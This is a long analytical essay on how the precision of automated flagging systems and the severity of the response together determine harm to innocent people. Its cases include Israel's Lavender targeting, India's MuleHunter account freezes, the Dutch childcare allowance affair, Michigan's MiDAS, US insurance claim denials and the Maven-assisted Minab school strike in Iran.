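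Identification errors still mattered. In the harm formula, a wrong flag adds one unintended victim because the number of strikes is fixed. But in A.'s example, a wrong flag leads the army to bomb a house with no militant in it, and all 11 people inside die. Ten wrong flags in 100 strikes therefore kill 110 people for no military gain. If a better model led the army to cancel those ten strikes, all 110 people would live. If the army instead bombed the homes of ten real militants, their families would die, and unintended deaths would fall by only ten.

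The officers' descriptions suggest that the army would have replaced the targets. One officer, C., said that if a strike did not go ahead, officers moved straight to the next name, with another 36,000 waiting.

### How many of the dead were fighters

The outcome data are much cruder than the arithmetic. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and The Guardian, used figures from a classified Israeli military intelligence database that lists 47,653 people the army considers active in the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. By May 2025, the database recorded 7,330 of them as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, 8,900 in all. Gaza's Health Ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then. If all 8,900 are among the 53,000, about 17% of the dead were named fighters and 83% were civilians. If only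 the certain deaths count, the civilian share is 86%.

Therese Pettersson of the Uppsala Conflict Data Programme, which has tracked wars since 1989, told the reporters that a share this high is very rare for a war as a whole. Only the Srebrenica and Rwanda genocides and the Russian siege of Mariupol have a higher civilian share in the programme's records.

The 83% figure covers deaths from every kind of attack over about 19 months, including ground fighting and strikes on buildings. No public data separate the strikes on Lavender's targets from the rest, so the 17% share can't be used to confirm or refute the 8% in A.'s example.

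The database may also undercount fighters. It leaves out members of the two groups whose bodies the army could not identify by name, and people who fought without belonging to either group. Intelligence sources told the reporters that the true number of dead fighters was probably higher. But the Health Ministry's total may also be too low, which could raise the civilian share. The Palestinian analyst Muhammad Shehada said the database was close to the figure Hamas and Islamic Jihad officials gave him in December 2024, which was around 6,500 losses, including political members.

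When the reporters first asked the army about the figures, its statement did not dispute them. Three weeks later, it told The Guardian that the figures were incorrect and did not match its data, without explaining further. Israeli leaders have publicly given much higher numbers of militants killed. The outgoing chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, said in January 2025 that Israel had killed 20,000. Even with that figure, 62% of the 53,000 dead would be civilians.

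### The army's reply

The army rejects both the description of Lavender and the account of how officers used it. *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024; last updated October 2026) describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups. The army says that Lavender is not a list of confirmed operatives whom soldiers may attack, and that being in the database is never enough to make someone a target.

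Under the army's rules, a trained analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The commander must weigh the expected military advantage against the expected harm to civilians for each strike, not for a whole category, and must use all reasonably available information. The army says its tools make this work more precise and less prone to error, and so help reduce unintended harm to civilians.

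In a statement to The Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether a person is one. It argued that Hamas hides its fighters and weapons among civilians. It defended unguided bombs as standard in developed militaries and said that trained pilots release them at a point the aircraft calculates for high precision. It added that the clear majority of its munitions were guided. It said it "outright rejects" the claim that it had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

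Some of this is compatible with what the officers said. They agreed that Hamas places military assets near civilians, but said that the army routinely chose to bomb suspected militants in homes where there was no military activity. Abraham cites an American intelligence estimate, reported by CNN in December 2023, that about 45% of the air force's munitions in Gaza were unguided. That would mean most were guided, as the army claims. But even an unguided bomb destroys the house if it lands exactly where the pilot intended, and neither the estimate nor the army's claim shows which kind fell on the homes of junior targets.

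The army's account is largely about what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they did. Written procedures are weak evidence of practice in the first weeks of a war, when officers were under pressure for more targets. Some evidence from outside Abraham's interviews also points to looser practice. According to Country News, the army acknowledged to The New York Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, but maintained that its forces had followed the law throughout. The Jerusalem Post describes a Washington Post investigation that found that senior Israeli officers had debated whether AI recommendations received enough scrutiny.

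The denial that any system predicts who is a militant is harder to accept. In a February 2023 presentation, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200 described a tool "for finding new terrorists" that scores people by how likely they are to be associated with a militant group. Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology.

The officers' accounts also partly conflict. One of them, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs. Others said that the army approved the general use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, and that the homes of everyone on them became targets only a few weeks after that. The officers may have served in different units and seen different parts of the campaign. But nobody can say confidently how many strikes followed the full sequence from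 score to bombed house, and multiplying 37,000 names by ten civilians would be a serious mistake.

### Blaming the model or the policy

B. defended the system, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism far more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another officer thought that bombing houses to kill junior militants was at least more ethical than toppling empty high-rises merely to cause destruction. Both defences depend on what the army would have done otherwise. Lavender may have spared some people if the alternative was angrier and less selective bombing, but it helped to kill a great many if the alternative was the old procedure, under which the army targeted a few dozen carefully researched commanders.

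Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites an account that could support either view, of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. Halevi reported that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. When told that the army did not have that many approved targets, Netanyahu said he didn't care about targets and wanted buildings brought down. By 10 November, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. Ben Daniel argues that the leaders already intended mass killing and that AI supplied the means, by producing targets fast enough and making the bombing look like thousands of separate, lawful decisions. In his view, a system can make each strike more precise and still lead to far more harm, because it makes many more strikes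 possible.

A second system, The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), also contributed to the increase. It suggests buildings to attack rather than people. The army said it speeds up targeting while reducing civilian casualties, and critics called it unproven at best, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). Some of the buildings were what the army calls "power targets", such as high-rises and public buildings. Intelligence sources in Transcend's *‘A Mass Assassination Factory’*, a repost of an earlier +972 investigation, said the main purpose of bombing them is to harm Palestinian civil society so that civilians put pressure on Hamas. On that account, identifying these buildings more accurately would not protect civilians, because the strikes are meant to harm them.

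Others worry that focusing on the technology draws blame away from the people in charge. Experts in law and AI warfare told +972 Magazine in April 2024 that the deaths resulted from deliberate human decisions. The technology writer Brian Merchant says, "The problem isn't with the AI." In his view, AI gives armies a rationale for being more violent and careless, or for doing what they already wanted to do. If the public treats the deaths as a software failure, the obvious remedy is better software, and nobody has to answer for the decisions to target militants of every rank, strike them at home, save on guided bombs and accept 15 or 20 dead civilians for one junior militant. *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026), a documentary named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, similarly uses testimony from people who took part to argue that the killing of civilians was calculated and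 intentional.

Ben Daniel and Merchant disagree less than they seem to. The technology affected how many strikes the army could carry out, while policy largely determined how many civilians could die in each one. That policy could change quickly. B. said that after the first week of the war, the army cut the number of civilians it would accept killing per junior target from 15 to five. Officers then found it very difficult to attack, because they could not bomb a house when the whole family was at home. Later the army raised the number again.

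## All-or-nothing responses to a flag: frozen accounts and stopped benefits

An officer in Gaza who found a junior target at home with his family could bomb the house or leave it alone. A bank that suspects a customer has several options between doing nothing and freezing the account, and it can undo most of them.

Some fraud models score each payment in a fraction of a second, and the bank's rules then determine whether to approve it, ask the customer for more proof or decline it. The National Payments Corporation of India supplies banks with models that raise alerts and decline transactions, according to TaxGuru's *Govt Deploys AI to Combat Digital Payment Frauds* (2026). Other models score whole accounts for signs that they are mule accounts, which criminals use to receive stolen money and pass it on. An analyst usually reviews the highest-scoring accounts and decides what to do, though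 a bank can also automate the response.

### From an extra check to a closed account

The mildest response to a flag is extra authentication, such as a code or a phone call to confirm a payment. A hold on the disputed sum, which Indian courts call a lien, leaves the rest of the balance usable. A freeze stops all money from leaving the account. Closure ends the customer's relationship with the bank, and the customer may struggle to open an account elsewhere.

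Suppose a model flags 1,000 accounts with a precision of 90%, so 100 of the customers have done nothing wrong. Each has $3,000 in the bank, including a $500 payment that the bank considers suspicious. The costs in this table are invented, but their order is realistic.

| Response | What an innocent customer loses | Cost per person | Cost for all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra authentication | A few minutes | $1 | $100 |
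| Hold on the disputed $500 for a month | The use of that money | $20 | $2,000 |
| Freeze of the whole account for a month | Missed rent and loan payments, fees, borrowing | $300 | $30,000 |
| Closure | The account, and weeks spent moving salary and bills | $1,000 | $100,000 |

Precision is the same in every row, but the harm to innocent customers varies a thousandfold. For freezes to do them no more harm than holds, the model could make only six or seven mistakes in 1,000 flags, a precision of about 99.3%.

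The milder responses also stop less fraud. A criminal who controls the customer's phone can pass the extra check, and a hold on $500 does nothing about the next stolen payment to arrive. Suppose a freeze saves fraud victims $400 more than a hold for each real mule account. It costs each innocent customer $280 more, so if q is the probability that a flag is right, the freeze is better when

400q > 280(1 − q)

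which means when q is above 41%. At 90% precision, a bank that counted everybody's losses equally would freeze the accounts. At 20% it would only hold the disputed sums.

Precision matters a good deal here, but a bank doesn't have to treat every flag alike. It could freeze the accounts with a 95% probability of being mules and hold only the disputed sum in those with a 30% probability, or it could freeze an account for a day while an analyst phones the customer. If a day's freeze stops most of the extra fraud and costs each innocent customer $10, the bank can keep the same model and cut the 100 innocent customers' total loss from $30,000 to $1,000.

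Regulators have considered other mild responses. India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), has suggested delaying transfers above ₹10,000 (roughly $110) by an hour, one of four options reported in Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes 1-hour Delay For High Value Digital Transactions To Curb Fraud*. A bank can also make further checks before opening an account if the applicant's name appears in data on known money mules (Saha, 2026, *RBI Targets Mule Accounts With AI*).

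### MuleHunter and India's frozen accounts

India has a published claim of high accuracy and many complaints about frozen accounts. In December 2024, the Reserve Bank's innovation subsidiary announced MuleHunter.AI, which scores accounts for risk using transactions and customer profiles. By July 2026, 29 banks had adopted it.

Suvendu Pati, a senior Reserve Bank official, said in August 2025 that 90% of MuleHunter's alerts were correct, whereas 80% of the alerts on other platforms were false, according to Asia Insurance Post's *15 more banks to implement RBI's MuleHunter in next 2 months* (2025). These figures describe precision. At the same event he said that Canara Bank had reached 95% accuracy in detecting mule accounts, according to Moneycontrol's *RBI's fraud detection tool MuleHunter AI expands reach* (2025), which does not define the measure. If he meant the share of all accounts classified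 correctly, a program that flagged nobody would do better, because mule accounts are surely far fewer than one in 20.

The 90% figure would be an achievement. MuleHunter detects about 20,000 mule accounts a month, according to the Reserve Bank's governor in Free Press Journal's *'AI-Enabled Tool Mule Hunter Detecting 20,000 Mule Accounts Every Month'*. If that is the number of alerts, about 18,000 are right and 2,000 are wrong. A platform on which 80% of alerts were false would have to flag 90,000 accounts to find the same 18,000 mules, and 72,000 of those flags would be wrong. The better model would wrongly flag 70,000 fewer customers a month. How much that is worth to them, and what happens to the 2,000 who are still wrongly flagged, depends on what the banks do with an alert.

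When MediaNama (2025) filed an information request, the Reserve Bank declined to reveal how many accounts banks had identified or acted on through MuleHunter. It said that it held the data in confidence for the banks and that disclosure could harm their competitive interests.

In December 2025, the Kerala High Court was dealing with nearly 200 cases a day about bank accounts and cyber fraud, according to its order in *Blue Star Alminium Door House v The Federal Bank and Another* (Verdictum, 2025). One man in Gujarat lost the use of his salary account over two incoming payments of ₹500 and ₹600, about $12 in all. Police investigating cybercrime complaints had traced money through a chain of accounts that included his, and the bank froze the account on their instructions. Nobody had accused him of a crime. In *Arjun Kuruveetil Peethambaran Versus The Police Inspector & Ors* (2026), the Gujarat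 High Court called the freeze disproportionate and ordered the bank to hold ₹1,100 and release the rest.

A building-materials supplier could not pay his own suppliers after a freeze over a disputed ₹36,000 spread to his accounts at several banks. Upadhyay (2026) reports in *Allahabad High Court Directs Banks To Follow MHA SOP For Frozen Accounts* that the court limited the hold to the disputed sum. The court also repeated an earlier ruling that police may ask a bank to hold a stated amount but not to block a whole account.

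Sometimes a bank freezes more than it was asked to. The Karnataka High Court ruled in June 2026 that a bank may not extend a limited freeze to the whole account merely because it expects more instructions, according to IndiaLaw's *Banks as Custodians, Not Arbiters* (2026). In a case before the Delhi High Court (2026), a bank had told a student that it was holding ₹21,674 when it had frozen everything he had.

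Freezes can also harm bystanders. Police have frozen the "mirror accounts" of small co-operative banks over payments linked to individual customers. Verdictum's *Police Requisitions Must Not Paralyse Banking Operations* (2026) reports a Kerala High Court ruling that such orders must not bring a whole co-operative bank to a halt, and that the bank must find and freeze the account linked to the fraud.

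None of these rulings shows that an AI flag caused a freeze. In the Gujarat and Allahabad cases, the events leading to the freeze began with a complaint to the police, so even a perfectly accurate MuleHunter would not have helped either man. As of December 2025, the Reserve Bank had no information on any formal co-ordination with the national cybercrime centre over MuleHunter. But in May 2026, the centre and the Reserve Bank's subsidiary agreed to share intelligence on mule accounts, according to AMLEGALS's *Mule Accounts and Cyber Fraud* (2026).

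Deccan Herald's *Banks to use AI based system to detect 'mule' accounts* (2025) provides the most direct link between AI and blocked accounts. The two-sentence item reports that a single state-owned bank "identified and blocked" 1.3 million accounts in a pilot. If precision was 90%, 130,000 of those accounts belonged to innocent customers. But at 20,000 detections a month, reaching 1.3 million would take more than five years, so the two figures probably count different things.

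Banks also freeze accounts on their own suspicion, as the Kerala court noted. Outlook Money's *When UPI Transactions Lead To 19 Month Debit Freeze* describes a student who lost access to his savings for 19 months after his bank's internal systems flagged some incoming payments. The story rests on a Reddit post and doesn't establish whether those systems used machine learning. In *M/S S.S. Enterprises vs Uco Bank & Ors* (Singh, 2026), a company asked the Delhi High Court to strike down another bank's rules. Those rules allowed the bank to block an account in real time merely because the customer had passed a fixed internal limit, a check that doesn't require AI.

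The Reserve Bank's new rules define a mule account as one used "knowingly or unknowingly" to move criminal money, according to Business Standard's *RBI allows banks to place debit holds on highly suspicious transactions* (2026). If the people checking MuleHunter's alerts used a similar definition, some of the alerts counted as correct in the 90% figure concern customers who had no idea that anything was wrong. These innocent customers would be true positives, so a more accurate model would flag more of them.

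### Speed, secrecy and the cost of a mistake

Banks and police have a good reason to act before they are sure, because fraudsters quickly pass stolen money through several layers of accounts so that nobody can recover it. According to Pati, most mule transactions take place between 11 p.m. and 1 a.m., when many call centres are shut and victims cannot get help. Indians reported 2.8 million digital payment frauds worth ₹229 billion in 2025, up from 260,000 worth ₹5.5 billion in 2021. According to *India mule accounts surge in fraud schemes* (2026), the cybercrime centre had prevented ₹95 billion of fraud by identifying 2.7 million mule accounts. That comes to about ₹35,000 per account.

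The courts broadly accept this argument. Kerala High Court guidelines let a bank freeze a suspicious account without warning, provided it then tells the customer and gives reasons, according to Chambers' *Financial Crime 2026* (2026). Supreme Today's *Frozen Assets Unthawed* (2026) describes an April 2026 ruling by the Allahabad High Court that police need not give notice first but may freeze only the tainted amount.

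Money-laundering law can also forbid a bank from telling customers why it froze their accounts. In Britain, the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 makes it an offence for bank staff to reveal that they have reported a customer if this is likely to prejudice an investigation. American law also bars banks from telling customers about such a report. The purpose is sensible, since a launderer who is warned will move the money or destroy evidence, but these rules also mean that an innocent customer may face staff who know why the account is frozen and cannot say.

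The need for speed justifies freezing money before investigating, and the need for secrecy justifies telling the customer little, but neither justifies holding ₹60,000 when only ₹1,100 is in doubt, or holding it for 19 months. British law has moved in the same direction as the Indian courts. Since 2024, a bank has been able to let a customer use the rest of a balance as long as it keeps back the value of the suspected criminal property.

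India's new rules, issued on 27 November 2026 and binding from 1 July 2027, also set time limits. *The Power to Freeze Money, and the Governance to Wield It* (Gupta, 2026) sets out the procedure. To place a hold, a bank needs a high degree of suspicion and approval from a more senior level. It must promptly tell the customer why it has placed the hold, allow seven days for an explanation and decide within seven days of receiving one. If it keeps the hold, it must report the case to the police. It must lift the hold on the 31st day if no valid legal order to continue it has arrived within 30 days and the bank's own further checks have satisfied it.

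The Reserve Bank's September draft covered transactions of ₹1,000 or more flagged by monitoring systems, including AI, and made holds on whole accounts a last resort, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Sets July 1, 2027, Effective Date for Money-Mule Hold Directions* (2026). The final version warns banks against placing such holds mechanically. A 30-day limit would prevent another 19-month freeze, but people could still miss rent after a month without a salary. Gupta also doubts that small co-operative banks, which cannot run a fraud desk around the clock, can use the power fairly.

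The banks' incentives may be harder to fix than their procedures. The student in the Reddit story got ₹5,000 in compensation, or about ₹260 for each month without his money. *Digital arrest scams* (Roy, 2026) reports that on 30 November the Supreme Court asked the Reserve Bank to consider making banks more accountable for failing to detect suspicious transactions. A bank that pays for the fraud it misses and almost nothing for a wrongful freeze will treat C, the harm of acting on a false positive, as close to zero. The threshold C/(B + C) is then also close to zero, and the bank does best by freezing accounts at the slightest suspicion, however good its model is.

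### The Dutch childcare allowance

Governments have taken similar all-or-nothing action against people on benefits. The Dutch tax administration pays parents an advance allowance towards childcare costs and settles the amount later. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. If a parent could not account for part of the costs, often their own contribution, the administration demanded the whole year's allowance back.

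Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year. The allowance covers €10,000, and a parent has paid only €1,800 of the remaining €2,000. Under the strict rule, the parent must repay the full €10,000 because of a €200 shortfall. A proportionate rule would cut the allowance in line with the costs actually paid, and the parent would repay €167.

The model also had a serious fault. In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that it used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as an indicator of risk, and judged this unlawful and discriminatory. The authority later fined the tax administration €2.75 million over its handling of nationality data. The fault affected who was reviewed, but the repayment rule determined what happened to them afterwards.

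Under that rule, a better model could have made things worse. If staff review 1,000 files and 200 contain a small fault, the administration reclaims €2 million. If a more precise model selects the 1,000 files and 800 contain a small fault, the administration reclaims €8 million, and all 800 families were correctly flagged. Under the proportionate rule, it would reclaim about €133,000 from the same 800 families.

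The model also cannot explain the whole scandal. A 2017 report by the National Ombudsman covered 232 families whose payments the administration had stopped because it suspected their childminding agency of fraud. The administration had identified the families through the agency, so it did not need a risk score for each one.

Tax officials said the law left them no discretion, and parliament had demanded a hard line after a benefits fraud came to light in 2013. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, agreed with their reading until October 2019, when it ruled that the law allowed proportionate repayment. *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), the parliamentary committee's report on the affair, blamed ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax administration. The court's new reading helped a parent who was €200 short far more than any improvement to the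 model would have.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In Michigan, most of the fraud findings were wrong. In October 2013, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System), which compared claims with employers' records and applied fixed rules. When the records disagreed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants told a federal appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019) that if no answer came within ten days, MiDAS could issue a fraud finding that no employee had looked at. MiDAS created some of the discrepancies by averaging people's earnings over a quarter, which made it look as if they had been paid in weeks when they were out of work.

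The agency later reviewed 22,427 findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement. It concluded that 20,965 of them, or 93%, were not fraud, which puts the system's precision at about 7%.

The response was also severe. State law set the penalty at up to four times the alleged overpayment, on top of repayment and interest, and the agency could take wages and tax refunds to collect the debt. A person accused of wrongly receiving $2,000 could owe $10,000 before interest.

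Simple arithmetic separates the two problems. Suppose the number of findings stays the same, and each one concerns $2,000 and carries the fourfold penalty.

| | Repayment plus fourfold penalty | Repayment only |
|---|---|---|
| 7% precision | $210 million | $42 million |
| 93% precision | $15.7 million | $3.1 million |

The figures are the total demanded from innocent people. Dropping the penalty would have cut that total to a fifth, and raising precision to 93% would have cut it to about a thirteenth. So in Michigan, unlike in the Netherlands, accuracy was the larger problem. Having an employee call about each discrepancy first would have helped even more than either change, because most of the 20,965 people would have lost only a few minutes.

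The banks' argument about speed is weak here. A bank has to act before a thief moves the money, but the agency was reclaiming benefits it had already paid, in some cases years earlier. It could have spent another month checking a claim and lost almost nothing.

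## Deciding many cases at once: insurance denials and rapid strike campaigns

In Michigan, MiDAS could accuse someone of fraud without any employee seeing the file. Batching, in which a person approves hundreds of cases at once, may not protect people much better. The Israeli army batched its decisions when, based on one sample, it approved the general use of Lavender's lists.

Someone who approves a whole list usually relies on its average accuracy. Suppose a model flags 1,000 people with a precision of 90%. The 100 mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly. Perhaps 800 of the flags rest on solid evidence and are right 99% of the time, while the other 200 rest on thin evidence and are right only 54% of the time. Those 200 flags would then include 92 of the 100 mistakes. A reviewer who read the cases one by one could notice the thin evidence and set those cases aside, but one who approves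 the whole list acts on them as if each were 90% certain.

### Errors with a shared cause

A particular list can also be much worse than the average list. If each flag has a probability e of being wrong, a list of n flags contains ne mistakes on average. When the mistakes are independent, the actual number stays close to that average. But mistakes often share a cause, such as an outdated database, and then a single list can contain many more.

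The correlation ρ measures how strongly one mistake goes with others. At 0 the mistakes are independent, and at 1 the flags are all right or all wrong. Each flag adds e(1 − e) to the variance of the number of mistakes, and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of flags adds ρe(1 − e). The variance is therefore

ne(1 − e)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For 1,000 flags with a 10% chance of error, the average is 100 mistakes whatever the correlation, but the spread changes a great deal:

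| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of the number of mistakes | Number of independent cases whose error rate would vary as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 31 | 91 |
| 0.05 | 68 | 20 |
| 0.20 | 134 | 5 |
| 1 | 300 | 1 |

A correlation of only 0.05 makes the share of mistakes in the list as unpredictable as it would be in 20 independent decisions. Such a correlation could arise, for example, if nine lists in ten contained about 78 mistakes and the tenth contained about 300. Longer lists would not be much more predictable, because some would still have a much higher share of mistakes than the rest.

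Even though the average is 100 mistakes either way, the bad lists matter, partly because tests can easily miss them. An organisation that tried the model on five lists would have a 59% chance of seeing only ordinary ones, and in that case it would report an error rate of about 8%.

When errors share a cause, the one advantage is that whoever finds it can correct every affected case. Batching also wastes that advantage. Suppose a list of 1,000 cases contains 300 mistakes, staff work through 50 cases a day, and the first complaint reveals the problem after two days. Staff can stop after deciding 100 cases, about 30 of them wrongly. If somebody instead approves the whole list on the first morning, all 300 mistakes take effect before anyone complains.

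Checking 20 random cases from each new list would catch most bad lists, since a bad list would yield about six mistakes and an ordinary one fewer than two. But the checkers need information that the model did not have. If they look the cases up in the same outdated database the model used, they will find nothing wrong.

### Claims denied in bulk

The best-known insurance case is PxDx, a system at the American health insurer Cigna that, according to the company, involves no machine learning. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) described it in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. The software checks whether the diagnosis on each claim is one for which Cigna accepts the treatment. If it isn't, a company doctor can reject the claim in a batch with others, without opening the patient's file.

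Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, whereas five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours. The doctors were not reading the files at that speed, but the average doesn't show how many of the denials were wrong.

Cigna replied that PxDx is a simple sorting tool that speeds up payment, and that nobody goes without care because of it, since it reviews claims after treatment. This does limit the harm to each patient, who is usually left with a bill of a few hundred dollars. But one wrong entry in the list affects every patient with the same combination of treatment and diagnosis. When Cigna considered adding a test of the autonomic nervous system to the list in 2014, it estimated that it would deny about 17,800 claims a year that it would previously have paid.

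UnitedHealth, another large insurer, faces a lawsuit over an actual prediction model. The model, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or similar facility after leaving hospital, by comparing the patient with earlier ones. The families of two patients who had died sued the company in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that it used these forecasts to cut off payment, overriding the patients' doctors, although it knew that 90% of appealed denials were reversed. UnitedHealth says that the tool only helps plan care, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's rules.

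In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed five of the seven claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed. At the start of 2026, the case was in discovery, the stage at which the parties must hand over documents, and the court had made no finding on how accurate nH Predict is or whether it caused any wrongful denial.

Other evidence suggests that staff had little freedom to depart from the forecasts. Ross and Herman (2023), reporting for the medical news site STAT, found that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the forecast, and later within 1%. For a forecast of 17 days, 1% is about four hours. A Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's insurance arm had denied 10.9% of requests for this kind of care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The subcommittee did not establish how much of the increase the model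 caused.

Even a well-calibrated forecast of a patient's stay is a poor limit on coverage. If half the patients with a forecast of 17 days need to stay longer, an insurer that stops paying on day 17 cuts them off too early. Such a rule can produce thousands of wrong denials at once, even when the model is right on average.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The 90% reversal rate covers only denials that were appealed, though the lawsuit and many news reports present it as nH Predict's error rate. The complaint puts the share of policyholders who appeal at about 0.2%. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nothing is known about the other 9,980, so the true share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

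The people who appeal are not a random sample of those denied. They probably have stronger cases than most, or relatives with time to pursue an appeal. Some win because they send in records the insurer had never seen, so the original denial may have been reasonable on the evidence available. An appeal also tests the insurer's decision, which may differ from the model's forecast.

Figures for Medicare Advantage, under which private insurers cover older Americans with public money, show how wide the gap can be. The health research group KFF found that these insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials and won at least partly in 81.7% of those appeals. The inspector general of the US health department took a better approach in a 2022 report, having experts review a random sample of denials from 2019. Only 13% of the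 denied requests in the sample had met Medicare's coverage rules.

If that 13% rate also held in 2023, insurers wrongly denied about 416,000 requests that year. Appeals reversed about 306,000 denials, so even if every reversal corrected a mistake, about 110,000 wrong denials stood. Insurers benefit when people don't appeal, and Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would contest a PxDx denial.

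Medicare's own pilot gives some companies a similar incentive. Since January 2026, WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) has used AI to help check requests for certain treatments in six states before Medicare agrees to pay. Medicare has reason to check some of these treatments more closely, since its spending on skin substitutes, one of the products covered, rose from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024. But Medicare pays the technology companies a share of the spending they avert, adjusted for the quality of their work, so a company can earn money from a wrong denial if nobody catches it.

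A licensed clinician must make every denial under WISeR, but doctors signed Cigna's denials too, so this requirement alone does not ensure careful review. The pilot should be judged on how long clinicians spend on each request, how many denials in a random sample are wrong, and how long patients wait for requests that are approved. The number of denials and the money saved would not show whether the denied care was needed.

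### A thousand targets in a day

A missile strike cannot be reversed, whereas an insurer can later pay a claim it wrongly denied. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. More than 1,000 targets were hit in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, as O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Maven, made by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports to suggest and rank targets, and it helps staff choose weapons. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets within 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026).

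A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds, but that figure doesn't show how carefully people reviewed each target. Many teams work in parallel, and fifty teams dividing the targets among them would have 72 minutes for each. The military also prepares many targets long before a war. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a list that the United States has compiled over decades. Military lawyers scrutinise the list, and human reviewers check it again 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

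The pace did affect the preparation, though. Planners reportedly added hundreds of locations to the potential target lists in the weeks before the war, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, citing The Washington Post. A Bloomberg investigation, summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), found that Maven had cut work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence and that mistakes will follow.

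Speed has benefits in war. The Washington Institute's analysis cites an American general who credits AI with getting threat warnings to pilots in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. A pilot in danger needs that warning at once, but analysts have far more time to assess a building that has stood in the same place for years.

### The school in Minab

One of the targets on the first day was a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed at least 157 people, 123 of them children, according to the monitoring group Airwars (2026), which identified the dead by name. Munitions experts identified the missile fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, and the United States is the only country in the war known to have that missile.

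The school building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall separating the school from the base went up between 2013 and 2016 (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). By 2018, images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. The school also had a website with photographs of its pupils.

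Officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry told Bloomberg how the mistake got through, in an account relayed by Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, and by EconoTimes:

| Stage | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|
| Intelligence | An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database, which still listed a military site |
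| Recommendation | Maven included the site among those it recommended for the first day |
| Staff review | Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent records |
| Civilian-harm review | Nobody carried one out; staff cuts had reduced Central Command's team from ten people to one |

The missed note also appears in an account by the Los Angeles Times, which The Decoder summarises.

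A test of Maven's accuracy would probably not have revealed any of this. Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects with about 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Air Force Times. Those figures are old, and they measure only how well objects visible in an image are identified. The reported problem in Minab was an incorrect stored label, so a system that read the label perfectly would have passed on the same mistake.

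The label also undermined the human review. If software and a reviewer each miss one wrong target in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred. If both rely on the same outdated record, they will still miss one in ten. Albergotti similarly argues that unless the reviewers compared new images with older ones, they had little reason to doubt the record.

Nobody outside the military knows how many other records were out of date. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, told Congress in May that his staff had looked into 39 incidents reported by The New York Times and that only Minab matched an American strike. This review has the same weakness as counting appeals, because it covers only the incidents journalists had found. Checking a random sample of the 13,000 targets would provide much better evidence.

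Still, the error rate may well have been low. If the school was the only misidentified target among the first 1,000, the list was 99.9% correct, even though at least 157 people died at the school.

### What is disputed about AI's part

Albergotti's sources, mostly former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, blame the human analysts who maintained the target list. They argue that AI probably would not have made this error, because it could have compared the images or found the school online. The military had software for comparing images, but reviewers normally requested it only after noticing an anomaly. It is unclear whether anyone requested it for Minab.

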